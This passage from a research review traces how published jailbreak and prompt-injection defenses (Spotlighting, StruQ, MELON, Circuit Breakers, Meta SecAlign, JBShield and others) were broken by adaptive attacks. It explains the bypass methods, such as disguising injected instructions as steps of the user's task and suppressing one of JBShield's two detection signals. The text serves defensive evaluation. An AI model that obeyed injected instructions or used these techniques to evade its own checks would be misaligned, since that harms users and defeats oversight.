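Another defense seemed so well tested that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to survive. It had ten detectors, one for each type of object, and checked a picture only with the detector for the label the classifier had chosen. Its creators tested it with an attack that tried to get past the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, which wasted much of the change the attack was allowed to make. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one detector at a time and lowered accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to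 37% in the other.

All thirteen defenses count as broken under the protocol, because the attacker succeeded in more than half of cases against each one, but they differed in how much protection they gave. Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, had a claimed accuracy of about 57%, and the re-test found 43.9%. The same model scored 42.5% without the defense, so about nine-tenths of the claimed improvement had disappeared. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, fell from 35% to 15%, but Tramèr and colleagues think its training gave the network some real resistance. The protocol records each model's score without the defense to measure how much the defense itself adds.

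None of the thirteen can count as reversed. Tramèr and colleagues didn't believe that any deployed system relied on them.

The three groups also differ in how far their results apply to other defenses. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers on one idea, Athalye and colleagues took nearly everything of one kind from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose for variety. Only the conference group can give even a rough failure rate, and it has just nine defenses. Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defenses show that an adaptive test by a defense's own creators is weak evidence that the defense works, since nearly all of those papers included one and the defenses were still broken.

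### Adversarial training and certified defenses

Adversarial training, which held in the 2018 re-test, is simple in principle. The developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. In symbols, training looks for network settings θ that achieve

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change of at most ε to each pixel. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst change, and the outer minimum is the developer's response.

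The method probably held up because it doesn't interfere with the gradient. Attacks on it work normally and sometimes succeed, so its creators could measure its weaknesses accurately. They had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. However, researchers had found the method hard to use on large collections of photographs, and training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

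Adding a second defense can weaken the first. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 30% in the re-test, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so the classifier had learned to resist only weak attacks.

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change to a given picture within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. A stronger attack can't overturn a correct proof, but the proof covers only changes within that limit. An auditor should therefore check the proof and whether the software matches it and, if both checks pass, record the defense as held within the limit.

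Neither approach transfers easily to language models, because both need a clear limit on what the attacker may change. Rando and colleagues therefore see little hope of equally principled defenses for these models. They add that even the narrow problem of small pixel changes was still largely unsolved in 2025, after a decade of work.

### How far the medical comparison holds

A defense can get weaker as attackers study it, whereas a blood-pressure drug should work about as well the year after its trial as during it. Antibiotics are a partial exception in medicine, because bacteria evolve resistance. Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. Surviving last year's attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defense will survive next year's, and a failure rate for defenses always depends on how hard people have tried to break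 them.

A break also differs from a drug trial as evidence, because it shows that a working attack exists, and anyone with the same model can run the attack to check. A trial estimates an average effect, so it needs many patients and can still mislead by chance. Counts of broken defenses therefore avoid many of the arguments about statistical significance that arise over the medical counts. Tramèr and colleagues broke defenses from thirteen teams, and the twelve teams that replied all confirmed the results.

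A "held" verdict is provisional, so it is weaker than a successful drug trial. A break also doesn't show how much a defense helps against weaker attackers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats this as an open question and tests nine image defenses against attackers who adapt but can't see inside the model. An audit might reasonably give one defense different verdicts for different attackers, if its creators claimed protection against each.

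Defenses also change much faster than drugs. An automatic jailbreak attack called GCG succeeded on nearly half of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), its success rate on OpenAI's models had fallen to about 5% by June 2024, probably because of safety patches. Rando and colleagues warn that companies often make such changes without announcing them, so a finding about a commercial model applies only to the version tested at the time.

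A patch may stop only the published attack, so the protocol treats a repaired defense as a new, untested entry. For example, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks a jailbreak defense and then proposes a rebuilt version. The original and rebuilt defenses would be separate entries, and the rebuilt one would need its own adaptive test by someone other than its creators.

The medical method for choosing and recording cases carries over almost unchanged, but a stronger test now means an attacker who has studied the defense and tried hard to beat it. The comparison with medicine is closest for defenses already in use, because finding out whether one reduces harm requires measuring its average effect, as in a drug trial. The re-tests of image classifiers didn't measure this.

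## Laboratory re-tests of groups of jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

Gradient-based attacks broke most of the image defenses, but they work less well on language models, where people often devise better attacks. So when Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defenses in October 2025, they used human attackers as well as automated attacks. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the study later appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

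### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The researchers chose the defenses to cover a wide range of techniques rather than sampling them from a list. Ten of the twelve target prompt injections, and the other two target jailbreaks. Two of the twelve defenses came from members of the team. Sander Schulhoff wrote the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites, and Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote the paper on StruQ, a training method. The researchers tested each defense alone, using the attacks they thought most likely to beat it, so no defense faced all four kinds of attacker.

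Gradient attacks change an input one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the model's internal calculations to find changes that make the forbidden answer more likely. They require full access to the model. The researchers found these attacks unreliable on language models and used them against only one defense.

Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to attack the defended system. The attacking model proposes an input, receives the system's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. After 32 sessions on the same target, training adjusts the attacking model to write more inputs like those that scored best.

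The evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate injections. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives some of them, along with the defended agent's responses, and tries to write better versions. Another model scores the new candidates from 1 to 10, and the best go into the pool. The search makes at most 800 queries per scenario.

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their attempts. The organizers didn't tell them whether a defense was running.

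Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles emails, calendars and chat messages, some of which contain planted instructions. The researchers chose 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The search attack's success rate is the share of these scenarios in which it succeeded at least once.

### What happened to each defense

The table compares what was known about each defense before the re-test with what the re-test found. Percentages are attack success rates. An asterisk marks a figure that Nasr and colleagues measured themselves by running one standard injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no defense, that injection succeeded 30% of the time, and the search attack succeeded in every scenario.

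| Defense | Family | Claim, or result on fixed attacks | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Below 2% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21%* | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% for the GCG attack | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Protection against unseen jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Secure against many hand-written injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
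| Protect AI | Classifier | 15%* | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26%* | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0%* | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28%* | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Detects existing and adaptive attacks | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0.24% with GPT-4o, 1.27% with Llama 3.3 | 76%, then 95% once the attacker knew the design |

All twelve defenses count as broken under the audit protocol, although the verdict on MELON is debatable. Some were already weak against the standard injection, which succeeded 26% of the time against PromptGuard and 28% against Model Armor, compared with 30% without either.

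### Why the protection didn't generalize

Prompting defenses are meant to keep the model following the user's request. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to mark untrusted text: put special symbols around it, replace every space in it with a special character, or encode it. They tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple injection that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarized the documents, replacing the spaces cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding the text cut it to zero.

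Hines and colleagues recommended against the version with surrounding symbols, because an attacker who learned the symbols could add fake ones. Nasr and colleagues' description of Spotlighting matches that weaker version, so their 99% doesn't show how well the other two versions work.

Many of the injections that beat the prompting defenses presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's task. Marking the text or repeating the request does little against this, because the model is still working on the user's task and treats the attacker's action as part of it.

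RPO automatically searches for text that makes a model refuse known jailbreaks, and adds that text to every prompt. Two papers reported weaknesses in it before Nasr and colleagues' re-test. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) reports that RPO stopped every GCG attack, but that many attacks from a stronger method called PAIR still got through on one model. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024), which proposes a rival defense, found that two standard attacks, not adapted to RPO, beat it 78% and 98% of the time on the model Starling-7B.

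Training-based defenses rely on a model generalizing from examples of attacks. StruQ, for instance, puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate slots and trains the model to obey only the instructions. *StruQ* (2024) describes the resulting models as secure against many hand-written injections and more resistant to optimized ones, though not secure against them. In the re-test, the attacking model learned to write data that looked like a system-level instruction, which worked in every case.

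Nasr and colleagues compare this failure to early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection against new ones. The adversarial training that held up in the 2018 re-test generated new attacks at every training step, which is harder to do with text.

Three of the four classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google hasn't disclosed how the fourth, Model Armor, works. Many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes, such as a reminder about a company procedure. A classifier given only the note can't easily distinguish a real procedure from an invented one. A classifier that blocked more of these notes would also block more legitimate text.

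Some of the classifiers were already blocking too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no defense, but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. PIGuard's 71% was the best result among the classifiers, but some of that resistance may come from how much it blocks in general. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72% of ordinary tasks, but the classifier stopped very few attacks.

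DataSentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025, *DataSentinel*) trained the DataSentinel detector as a game. One step searches for injections that hijack the main model without setting off the detector, and the next retrains the detector to catch them. This is closer to the adversarial training that worked for images, and they reported that the detector caught adaptive attacks.

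In the re-test, the attacking model had to get past the detector and also switch the main model from one task to another, for example from judging the mood of a text to judging whether it was spam. It failed at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly improved them. Its final attacks redefined the assigned task instead of openly replacing it. The detector did not flag them, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

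### MELON's guarantee and its gap

MELON's full title calls it "provable", so its failure needs more explanation. The basic design compares the agent's actions with those in a second run on a dummy request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, also propose a version with n different dummy requests, which averages the similarity scores and raises an alarm above a threshold θ. If μ is the expected score when an attack is present, then

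chance of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 dummy requests, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected score of 0.7, the chance of missing an attack is at most about 0.03%.

The formula is a standard result about averages, and it holds only if the expected score μ is above the threshold θ and the runs are independent. An attacker can undermine both assumptions with an injection that takes effect during the user's request but stays harmless during a summary or other dummy task. The two runs then take different actions, μ falls below θ, and adding more dummy requests doesn't help.

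The search attack found some injections like this by chance and succeeded in 76% of scenarios on the model Llama 3.3. When the researchers gave it MELON's design, it quickly found the general strategy and succeeded in 95%. Zhu and colleagues had tested MELON against only four fixed attack templates. In their own analysis of 66 attacks that got through, about 73% achieved the attacker's goal through the agent's written reply, which MELON doesn't check.

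The "broken" verdict is debatable because the re-test didn't stay strictly within the original threat model. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can plant text but can't see the model's inputs or outputs, while the search attack used the defended agent's responses as feedback. "Broken" still seems the better label, because a real attacker could get the same feedback by practicing on a private copy of the system.

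### People compared with automated search

The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in each. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries, while the search used up to 800.

This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the automated search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than it. The crowd's perfect score therefore came partly from its size. A system that survives one automated search may still fail against a crowd.

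The competition also recorded the share of individual submissions that succeeded with and without each defense. MELON looks better by this measure, cutting the share from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. That probably doesn't mean PromptGuard helps attackers, since each comparison used only one task and participants could put more effort into one challenge than another. MELON's result suggests that a broken defense can still make attackers work much harder.

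### How far the twelve results can be trusted

The search attack often needed only a small part of the large computing budget that Nasr and colleagues allowed. In scenarios where it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker could make that many attempts, though a company might notice them.

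The results can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers mostly followed each defense's original test, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. Even within AgentDojo, success rates depend heavily on the underlying model. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so both defenses would count as weakened rather than broken. The undefended model stopped the standard injection every time, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that more search would raise all of these rates.

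The choice of defenses is a bigger problem for estimating a failure rate. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the researchers had helped to design CaMeL. Excluding these designs was reasonable in a study of how to test defenses, but it removed some of the defenses most likely to withstand attack. The failure of all twelve tested defenses is strong evidence about defenses that depend on a model recognizing or resisting an attack, but it is little evidence about other designs.

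### Two earlier re-tests of eight defenses

Qiusi Zhan's team, mostly at the University of Illinois, had reached a similar result in March 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight defenses on 100 cases in which injected text instructs an agent to harm its user or steal data. The defenses were two detectors, a filter for improbable text, warnings, delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing and retraining. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded in more than half of the cases.

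The team used gradients to build text strings with two purposes. A string aimed at a detector, for example, had to make the agent obey the injection and make the detector report nothing wrong. One detector had caught 61% of plain injections, but on one agent it caught only 1% of the tailored ones. Filters for improbable text normally work well against machine-made strings, which tend to be gibberish, so the team beat the filter with a method that produces more natural wording.

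These attackers had full access to the agent, the detectors and the prompts, which an outsider attacking a commercial product wouldn't have. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and the team tested only six of the eight defenses on Llama. Plain injections succeeded against the undefended Llama agent in just 9% of cases, far less often than the tailored attacks did against a defended agent. This comparison shows how much optimization helps the attacker, but not how much protection each defense still gave. The team didn't measure the defenses' effect on ordinary tasks or test combinations of defenses.

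Google's results were less uniform. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, in which the attacker tried to steal a user's passport number through a calendar invitation. A single injection had to work across many conversations the attacker hadn't seen, which is harder than finding a separate attack for each scenario, as Nasr and colleagues did.

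The Google team ran three automated attacks against each defense. Attacks tuned against the defended model did at least as well as attacks tuned against the undefended one in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. The team suspects that those eight reflect the same problem as obfuscated gradients in image classifiers, where a defense makes it hard for an attacker to measure progress but doesn't remove the weakness. A tester who ran only attacks tuned against the defended model could therefore overrate a defense, so it makes sense to also try attacks tuned against the undefended one.

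A simple warning at the end of the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked best. It limited one of the strongest attacks to a 10.8% success rate. Putting instructions about injections before the untrusted text barely helped, and a version of Spotlighting with markers throughout the text also barely helped. The warning's drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for example when booking a flight.

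Google also trained the next model, Gemini 2.5, on successful attacks. Old injections that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked 18% of the time on the new model. New attacks tuned against Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. The team wrote that without this second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Adding the warning to the retrained model lowered the rate to 6.2%.

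Sandwiching and Protect AI's detector appear in two of the three studies, and some way of marking untrusted text appears in all three, so adding the studies together to get 28 broken or tested defenses would count some defenses more than once.

### Attacks that improve over several rounds

Jain and colleagues tested recent models protected only by their own training and ordinary instructions, so their benchmark does not test any published defense. It does help explain why brief tests are misleading. In a revised version of the study, attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0–1% in the first round to 7.9–16.8% within 15 rounds, a slightly smaller increase than in the first version.

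The researchers ran a control experiment on three scenarios to separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the model's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they also had 15 attempts. Much of the gain in these scenarios therefore came from learning.

In another set of tests, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when every attempt reached the model as a new conversation, but 17 when the model remembered earlier attempts. Someone who sends injections by email can often start fresh each time, so a test that lets the model remember may overestimate how well a defense works.

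When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different one. A fixed list of attacks collected on an older model could therefore make a new model look safe even if the new model is just as easy to attack in other ways.

Another defense added a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 41% to 26%. They fell from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario with forged review scores, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the model had to protect a password.

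Most of the main results come from five contests per scenario for each pair of models, and the agents had no real tools. The attackers were commercial models that sometimes refused to write attacks, so a determined person might do better.

### Output filtering in application code

Most of the defenses described so far depend on a model judging correctly. Another approach accepts that the model may make mistakes and uses ordinary software to block the consequences. The simplest version checks each reply for specific forbidden text before the user sees it.

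*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on a chatbot with three secrets in its hidden instructions, including an access token. An automated attacker, acting as a user, tried to extract them. It sent ten messages per round, kept the five most successful, and rewrote them for the next round. Both the attacker and the chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off.

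Of the nine configurations in the study, one had no defense and another was the full combination of defenses without the output filter. Five of the other seven lost most or all of the secrets within 300 rounds. Input screening failed after 39 rounds, written security rules after 49, delimiters after 84, an instruction hierarchy after 247, and sandwiching after 277. None of the five had been fully compromised after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much safer.

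The output filter let no attacks through. Deep and colleagues ran it three times on its own and three times combined with the other defenses, with 5,000 attacks per run. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, which matches three runs, but six runs would total 30,000.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring program checked for nearly the same text. The filter blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. The scoring program counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of at least seven words from those instructions. With a working filter, the leak count would therefore be zero almost by definition, however many attacks were tried. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that neither program would detect a secret the model had paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter.

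The matching rules also weakened the attacker, which used the leak score to choose which messages to improve. With the filter on, every message scored zero, so the attacker had little to guide it toward an encoded leak, even if some of its messages came close. A better test would credit the attacker for any reply from which a person could recover the secret.

The configuration without the output filter did better than the study's headline suggests. The remaining defenses had each failed alone, but when they were combined, only 23 of 5,000 attacks in a single run leaked anything, and the worst scored 0.10. A single secret was worth 0.30, so none of these attacks extracted a complete secret in readable form.

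The study still supports checking for forbidden strings when software knows exactly what they are, and preferably keeping passwords out of the prompt altogether. The same method can't stop most jailbreaks, since nobody can list every harmful answer in advance. A company that sells AI security testing produced the evidence with the University of Michigan, and the main tests used only one model and single messages instead of conversations.

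### Progent and limits on an agent's tools

Software that protects agents can check their actions instead of words. Before each action runs, Progent checks it against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, such as which accounts it may send money to. An injection may cause the agent to attempt a forbidden transfer, but it can't make the checking program allow the transfer.

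The weak point is that a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them during the task. LaunchSafe, a security company, targeted that model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, already approved step so that the model would permit it.

The adaptive attack failed against Progent. Averaged over three parts of AgentDojo, a standard injection succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with it. Repeating the study three times gave similar numbers. Progent's developers had reported rates of about 0.5–4.2% in their own adaptive tests on a stronger model.

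Progent therefore counts as having held, but the test was fairly weak because LaunchSafe wrote one attack template by hand and didn't use a search to improve it. The disguise may also have made the injection less persuasive to the agent itself, which would explain why the disguised injection did worse than the standard attack. Several of Nasr and colleagues' twelve defenses would also have looked strong against a hand-written template. PIGuard, for example, stopped the standard injection completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search beat it in 71% of scenarios.

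The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that struggled with many of the tasks. In the part of AgentDojo that simulates office work, no injection succeeded even without a defense, so the evidence about Progent comes only from the banking and chat tasks. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded 3.7% of the time and the standard attack 1.9%, a difference LaunchSafe considers too small to count as a bypass.

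The protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% with the standard injection and 26% with the adaptive one. Success on banking tasks hardly fell, but success on chat tasks fell from 48% to 21%. The system also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. A stronger model might write better rules and so block fewer user tasks, but this study didn't test one.

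An attacker may also do harm without breaking any rule. If a user's task requires sending email, the rules must allow some email, and an injection might misuse that permission. LaunchSafe lists this among the attacks it still has to try.

### CaMeL, a defense by design

CaMeL goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the organizer named in a calendar entry. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the entry, finds the organizer's address, and emails the notes there. A second model reads the calendar entry and extracts the address, but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program.

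If an attacker hides an instruction in the entry to delete the user's files, it has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting files. The attacker might still replace the organizer's address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before sending the email, it checks these labels against a security policy and can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

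According to figures collected by LaunchSafe, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within the threat model succeeded against CaMeL. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL's developers produced these results using a fixed set of attacks. The main argument for the design is that certain attacks can't work if the software works correctly, much as a proof protects a certified image classifier within a stated limit.

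The limit leaves out some important attacks. An injection in a document can still make the second model write a misleading summary, an attack the developers explicitly exclude from their threat model. They also demonstrated two ways private information could leak indirectly. In one, an attacker causes an error that occurs or not depending on the private data, so anyone who sees whether the program stopped can learn something about that data.

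Some useful tasks also don't fit CaMeL's design well. A user may want the agent to read an email and do whatever the sender reasonably asks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar. The untrusted text then has to influence the agent's actions, so CaMeL asks the user for approval. An attacker can try to trick the user into giving it, and a user who has to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests carefully.

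## Single defenses followed from publication to failure

A study that re-tests many defenses at once usually gives one result for each, on one date. It doesn't show how long a defense's claims stood before anyone tested them hard, or what its creators did next. Three defenses have enough published history to follow individually over time. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they attracted attention partly by failing, but they do show what the original tests missed.

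### Circuit Breakers, June 2024

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets around the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the model's internal states instead, so that it couldn't finish a harmful answer even after starting one.

As a model reads and writes, each layer of its network turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Zou and colleagues ran harmful texts and ordinary conversations through two copies of a model, one frozen and one in training. Training reduces

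loss = a × max(0, similarity of the two copies' representations of harmful text) + b × distance between the two copies' representations of ordinary text

The first term reaches zero when the new representation of harmful text points in a direction unrelated to the old one. The second term preserves the model's ordinary behavior. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

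The method cut the share of harmful requests answered from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B, averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack. Scores for general ability fell by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" because it targets the harmful answer rather than any particular way of obtaining it.

One of the nine attacks altered embeddings, the numbers a model converts each token into before processing it. An ordinary attacker has to choose words, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can change these numbers directly and create inputs that no text could produce. This attack succeeded 9.6% of the time on the defended Llama model and 15.7% on Mistral.

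In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that a faulty attack had produced those low figures. An attack that often fails even with unlimited changes to the input is probably faulty, as was the case for image classifiers. In July 2024, one month after the defense appeared, they changed how the attack adjusted the input and gave it a better starting point. Its success rate rose to 51.7% on Llama and 57.2% on Mistral. When they also collected 20 answers per request during the attack, it succeeded on every request for both models.

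Part of that last increase came from giving the attack twenty attempts per request, but its success rate was already above 50% without them. The attack also reached 100% on three models without the defense, so Circuit Breakers gave no visible protection against an attacker making this much effort.

Zou and colleagues had called embedding attacks unrealistically strong, but they had also used them to represent the worst case and reported the low success rates as evidence of robustness. The break therefore falls within the threat model they claimed. It matters mostly for models with public weights, since a user of a commercial chatbot can't change its embeddings. Zou and colleagues had published their code and trained models, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with the re-test.

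A month later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested what an ordinary user could do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they asked experienced testers to extract answers to 240 harmful requests by chatting with defended models. Each tester had 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried each one. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

The models included plain Circuit Breakers and Cygnet, a model from the security firm Gray Swan that combines Circuit Breakers with related methods. In the original tests, Cygnet had stopped every attack except the embedding attack, which succeeded 7.9% of the time. The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, and successful attacks took 16.5 minutes on average. They did better against Cygnet than against plain Circuit Breakers, the reverse of the result with automated attacks. A defense's ranking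 under automated attack may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will do against people.

The study collected 537 successful conversations across all the defenses it tested, including one that used unlearning. These conversations averaged about five user messages each, and 92% of the successes on the 240 harmful requests needed more than one message. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so most of these jailbreaks fall outside it. That limit is hard to justify for a chatbot, whose users can send another message. Li and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated success rates too closely, because the human and automated attackers worked under different conditions.

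Later attacks on Circuit Breakers varied widely in their success. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (October 2024) described a program that generates gibberish strings to add to harmful requests. With 200 strings per request, it beat the defense on 10 of 520 requests in one set and on none of 100 in another. A year later, a reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every request using ordinary text.

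Cygnet is evidence that Circuit Breakers had some use beyond the original paper. Gray Swan offered the model through an online interface, which Li and colleagues used to attack it. However, several of the defense's inventors worked at or advised Gray Swan, so this isn't adoption by an independent company. The attack's 70.4% success rate shows that Cygnet often failed, but it doesn't establish a reversal, because Circuit Breakers may still have added significant protection.

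### Meta SecAlign, July 2025

Meta SecAlign grew out of an earlier defense called SecAlign. Both pair each training document with a good answer, which does what the user asked, and a bad one, which obeys the planted instruction. Training reduces

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability from the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favors the good answer over the bad one more strongly than the original did.

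SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the document. In a September 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that models learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's own request. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without any defense and 6.2% with SecAlign. Meta SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start and trains on answers written by the original model. With it, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and Chen and colleagues can't fully explain why it did better than the undefended model.

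Planted instructions succeeded against Meta SecAlign 1.9% of the time in AgentDojo's fixed test. The test was weak, since they succeeded only 14.7% of the time even against the undefended model.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) appeared in the same month as Meta SecAlign and gave reason to suspect that the new defense might be vulnerable. It describes an attack on the older SecAlign by someone with full access to the model. The attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, and succeeded in 23 of 40 cases on a Llama 3 model.

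Meta SecAlign itself lasted three months, until Nasr and colleagues' 96% result in October 2025, which fell within the claimed threat model.

Two studies show how much the result depends on the attacker. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found that fixed templates almost never worked on the 70B model, while an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning exposed gaps in the defense. *PISmith* (2026) compared several attackers on the smaller 8B version, using 13 sets of tasks.

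| Attacker in *PISmith* | Success on first attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard search methods | 11%, 16% and 21% | Not given |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith's trained attacker | 87% | 100% |

A tester who used only the standard search methods would have concluded that the defense was weakened at most. PISmith's attacker was trained on only 100 examples from one set of tasks, and it worked on the other 12 sets without further training. Such an attacker can therefore be trained once and reused in many later attacks.

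Chen and colleagues have accepted these results. In their revised paper, they cite the successful attacks and conclude that the problem "is not solved". They also report their own test of GCG, the gradient-based attack, which succeeded 47.1% of the time on the defended 70B model and 98.1% on the undefended one. Yet in the same paper they call the model "robust and powerful enough for secure agentic use", which is hard to reconcile with a 96% attack success rate. Chen and others have since proposed new training methods, including one based on adversarial training.

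Other researchers still use Meta SecAlign as a baseline. In November 2026, *DefenseComposer* recorded no successful attacks on the 8B version. But the same small model was too weak an agent to hijack even without the defense, so the result is almost no evidence about its security.

Meta released the defended models under licenses that allow commercial use, so companies could adopt them, but the licenses aren't evidence that any product relied on the defense. Meta SecAlign therefore counts as broken but not as reversed.

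### JBShield, February 2025

JBShield reads a model's internal states to detect jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *JBShield* that a jailbroken model still recognizes a harmful request as harmful, but that a second internal signal pushes it to comply.

To find the first signal, they compare the model's states on 30 harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones and extract the main direction in which they differ. Comparing jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts gives the second. JBShield then scores how closely each new prompt matches the two directions, and flags it if

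harm score ≥ first threshold, and jailbreak score ≥ second threshold

When it flags a prompt, it strengthens the harm signal inside the model and weakens the jailbreak signal, so that the model should refuse.

The defense cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across five small open models and nine attacks. Zhang and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks that tried to manipulate the two signals. None of the 50 prompts in each attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B, and the highest success rate on any model was 18%. This was careful testing by the field's standards, and the USENIX Security conference accepted the paper.

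In May 2026, 15 months after JBShield was published, *Revisiting JBShield* exploited the defense's detection rule, which requires two signals to be present. An attacker can avoid detection by suppressing either one. The researchers tried three versions of GCG on Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests.

The first version weakened only the model's tendency to refuse. It produced 98 candidate prompts, but JBShield caught nearly all of them and six succeeded. The second lowered the harm score without targeting refusal, and 47 of its 94 candidates succeeded. The third did both, and 47 of its 88 candidates succeeded. All 88 still triggered the jailbreak signal, but none triggered the harm signal, so the detector let them through.

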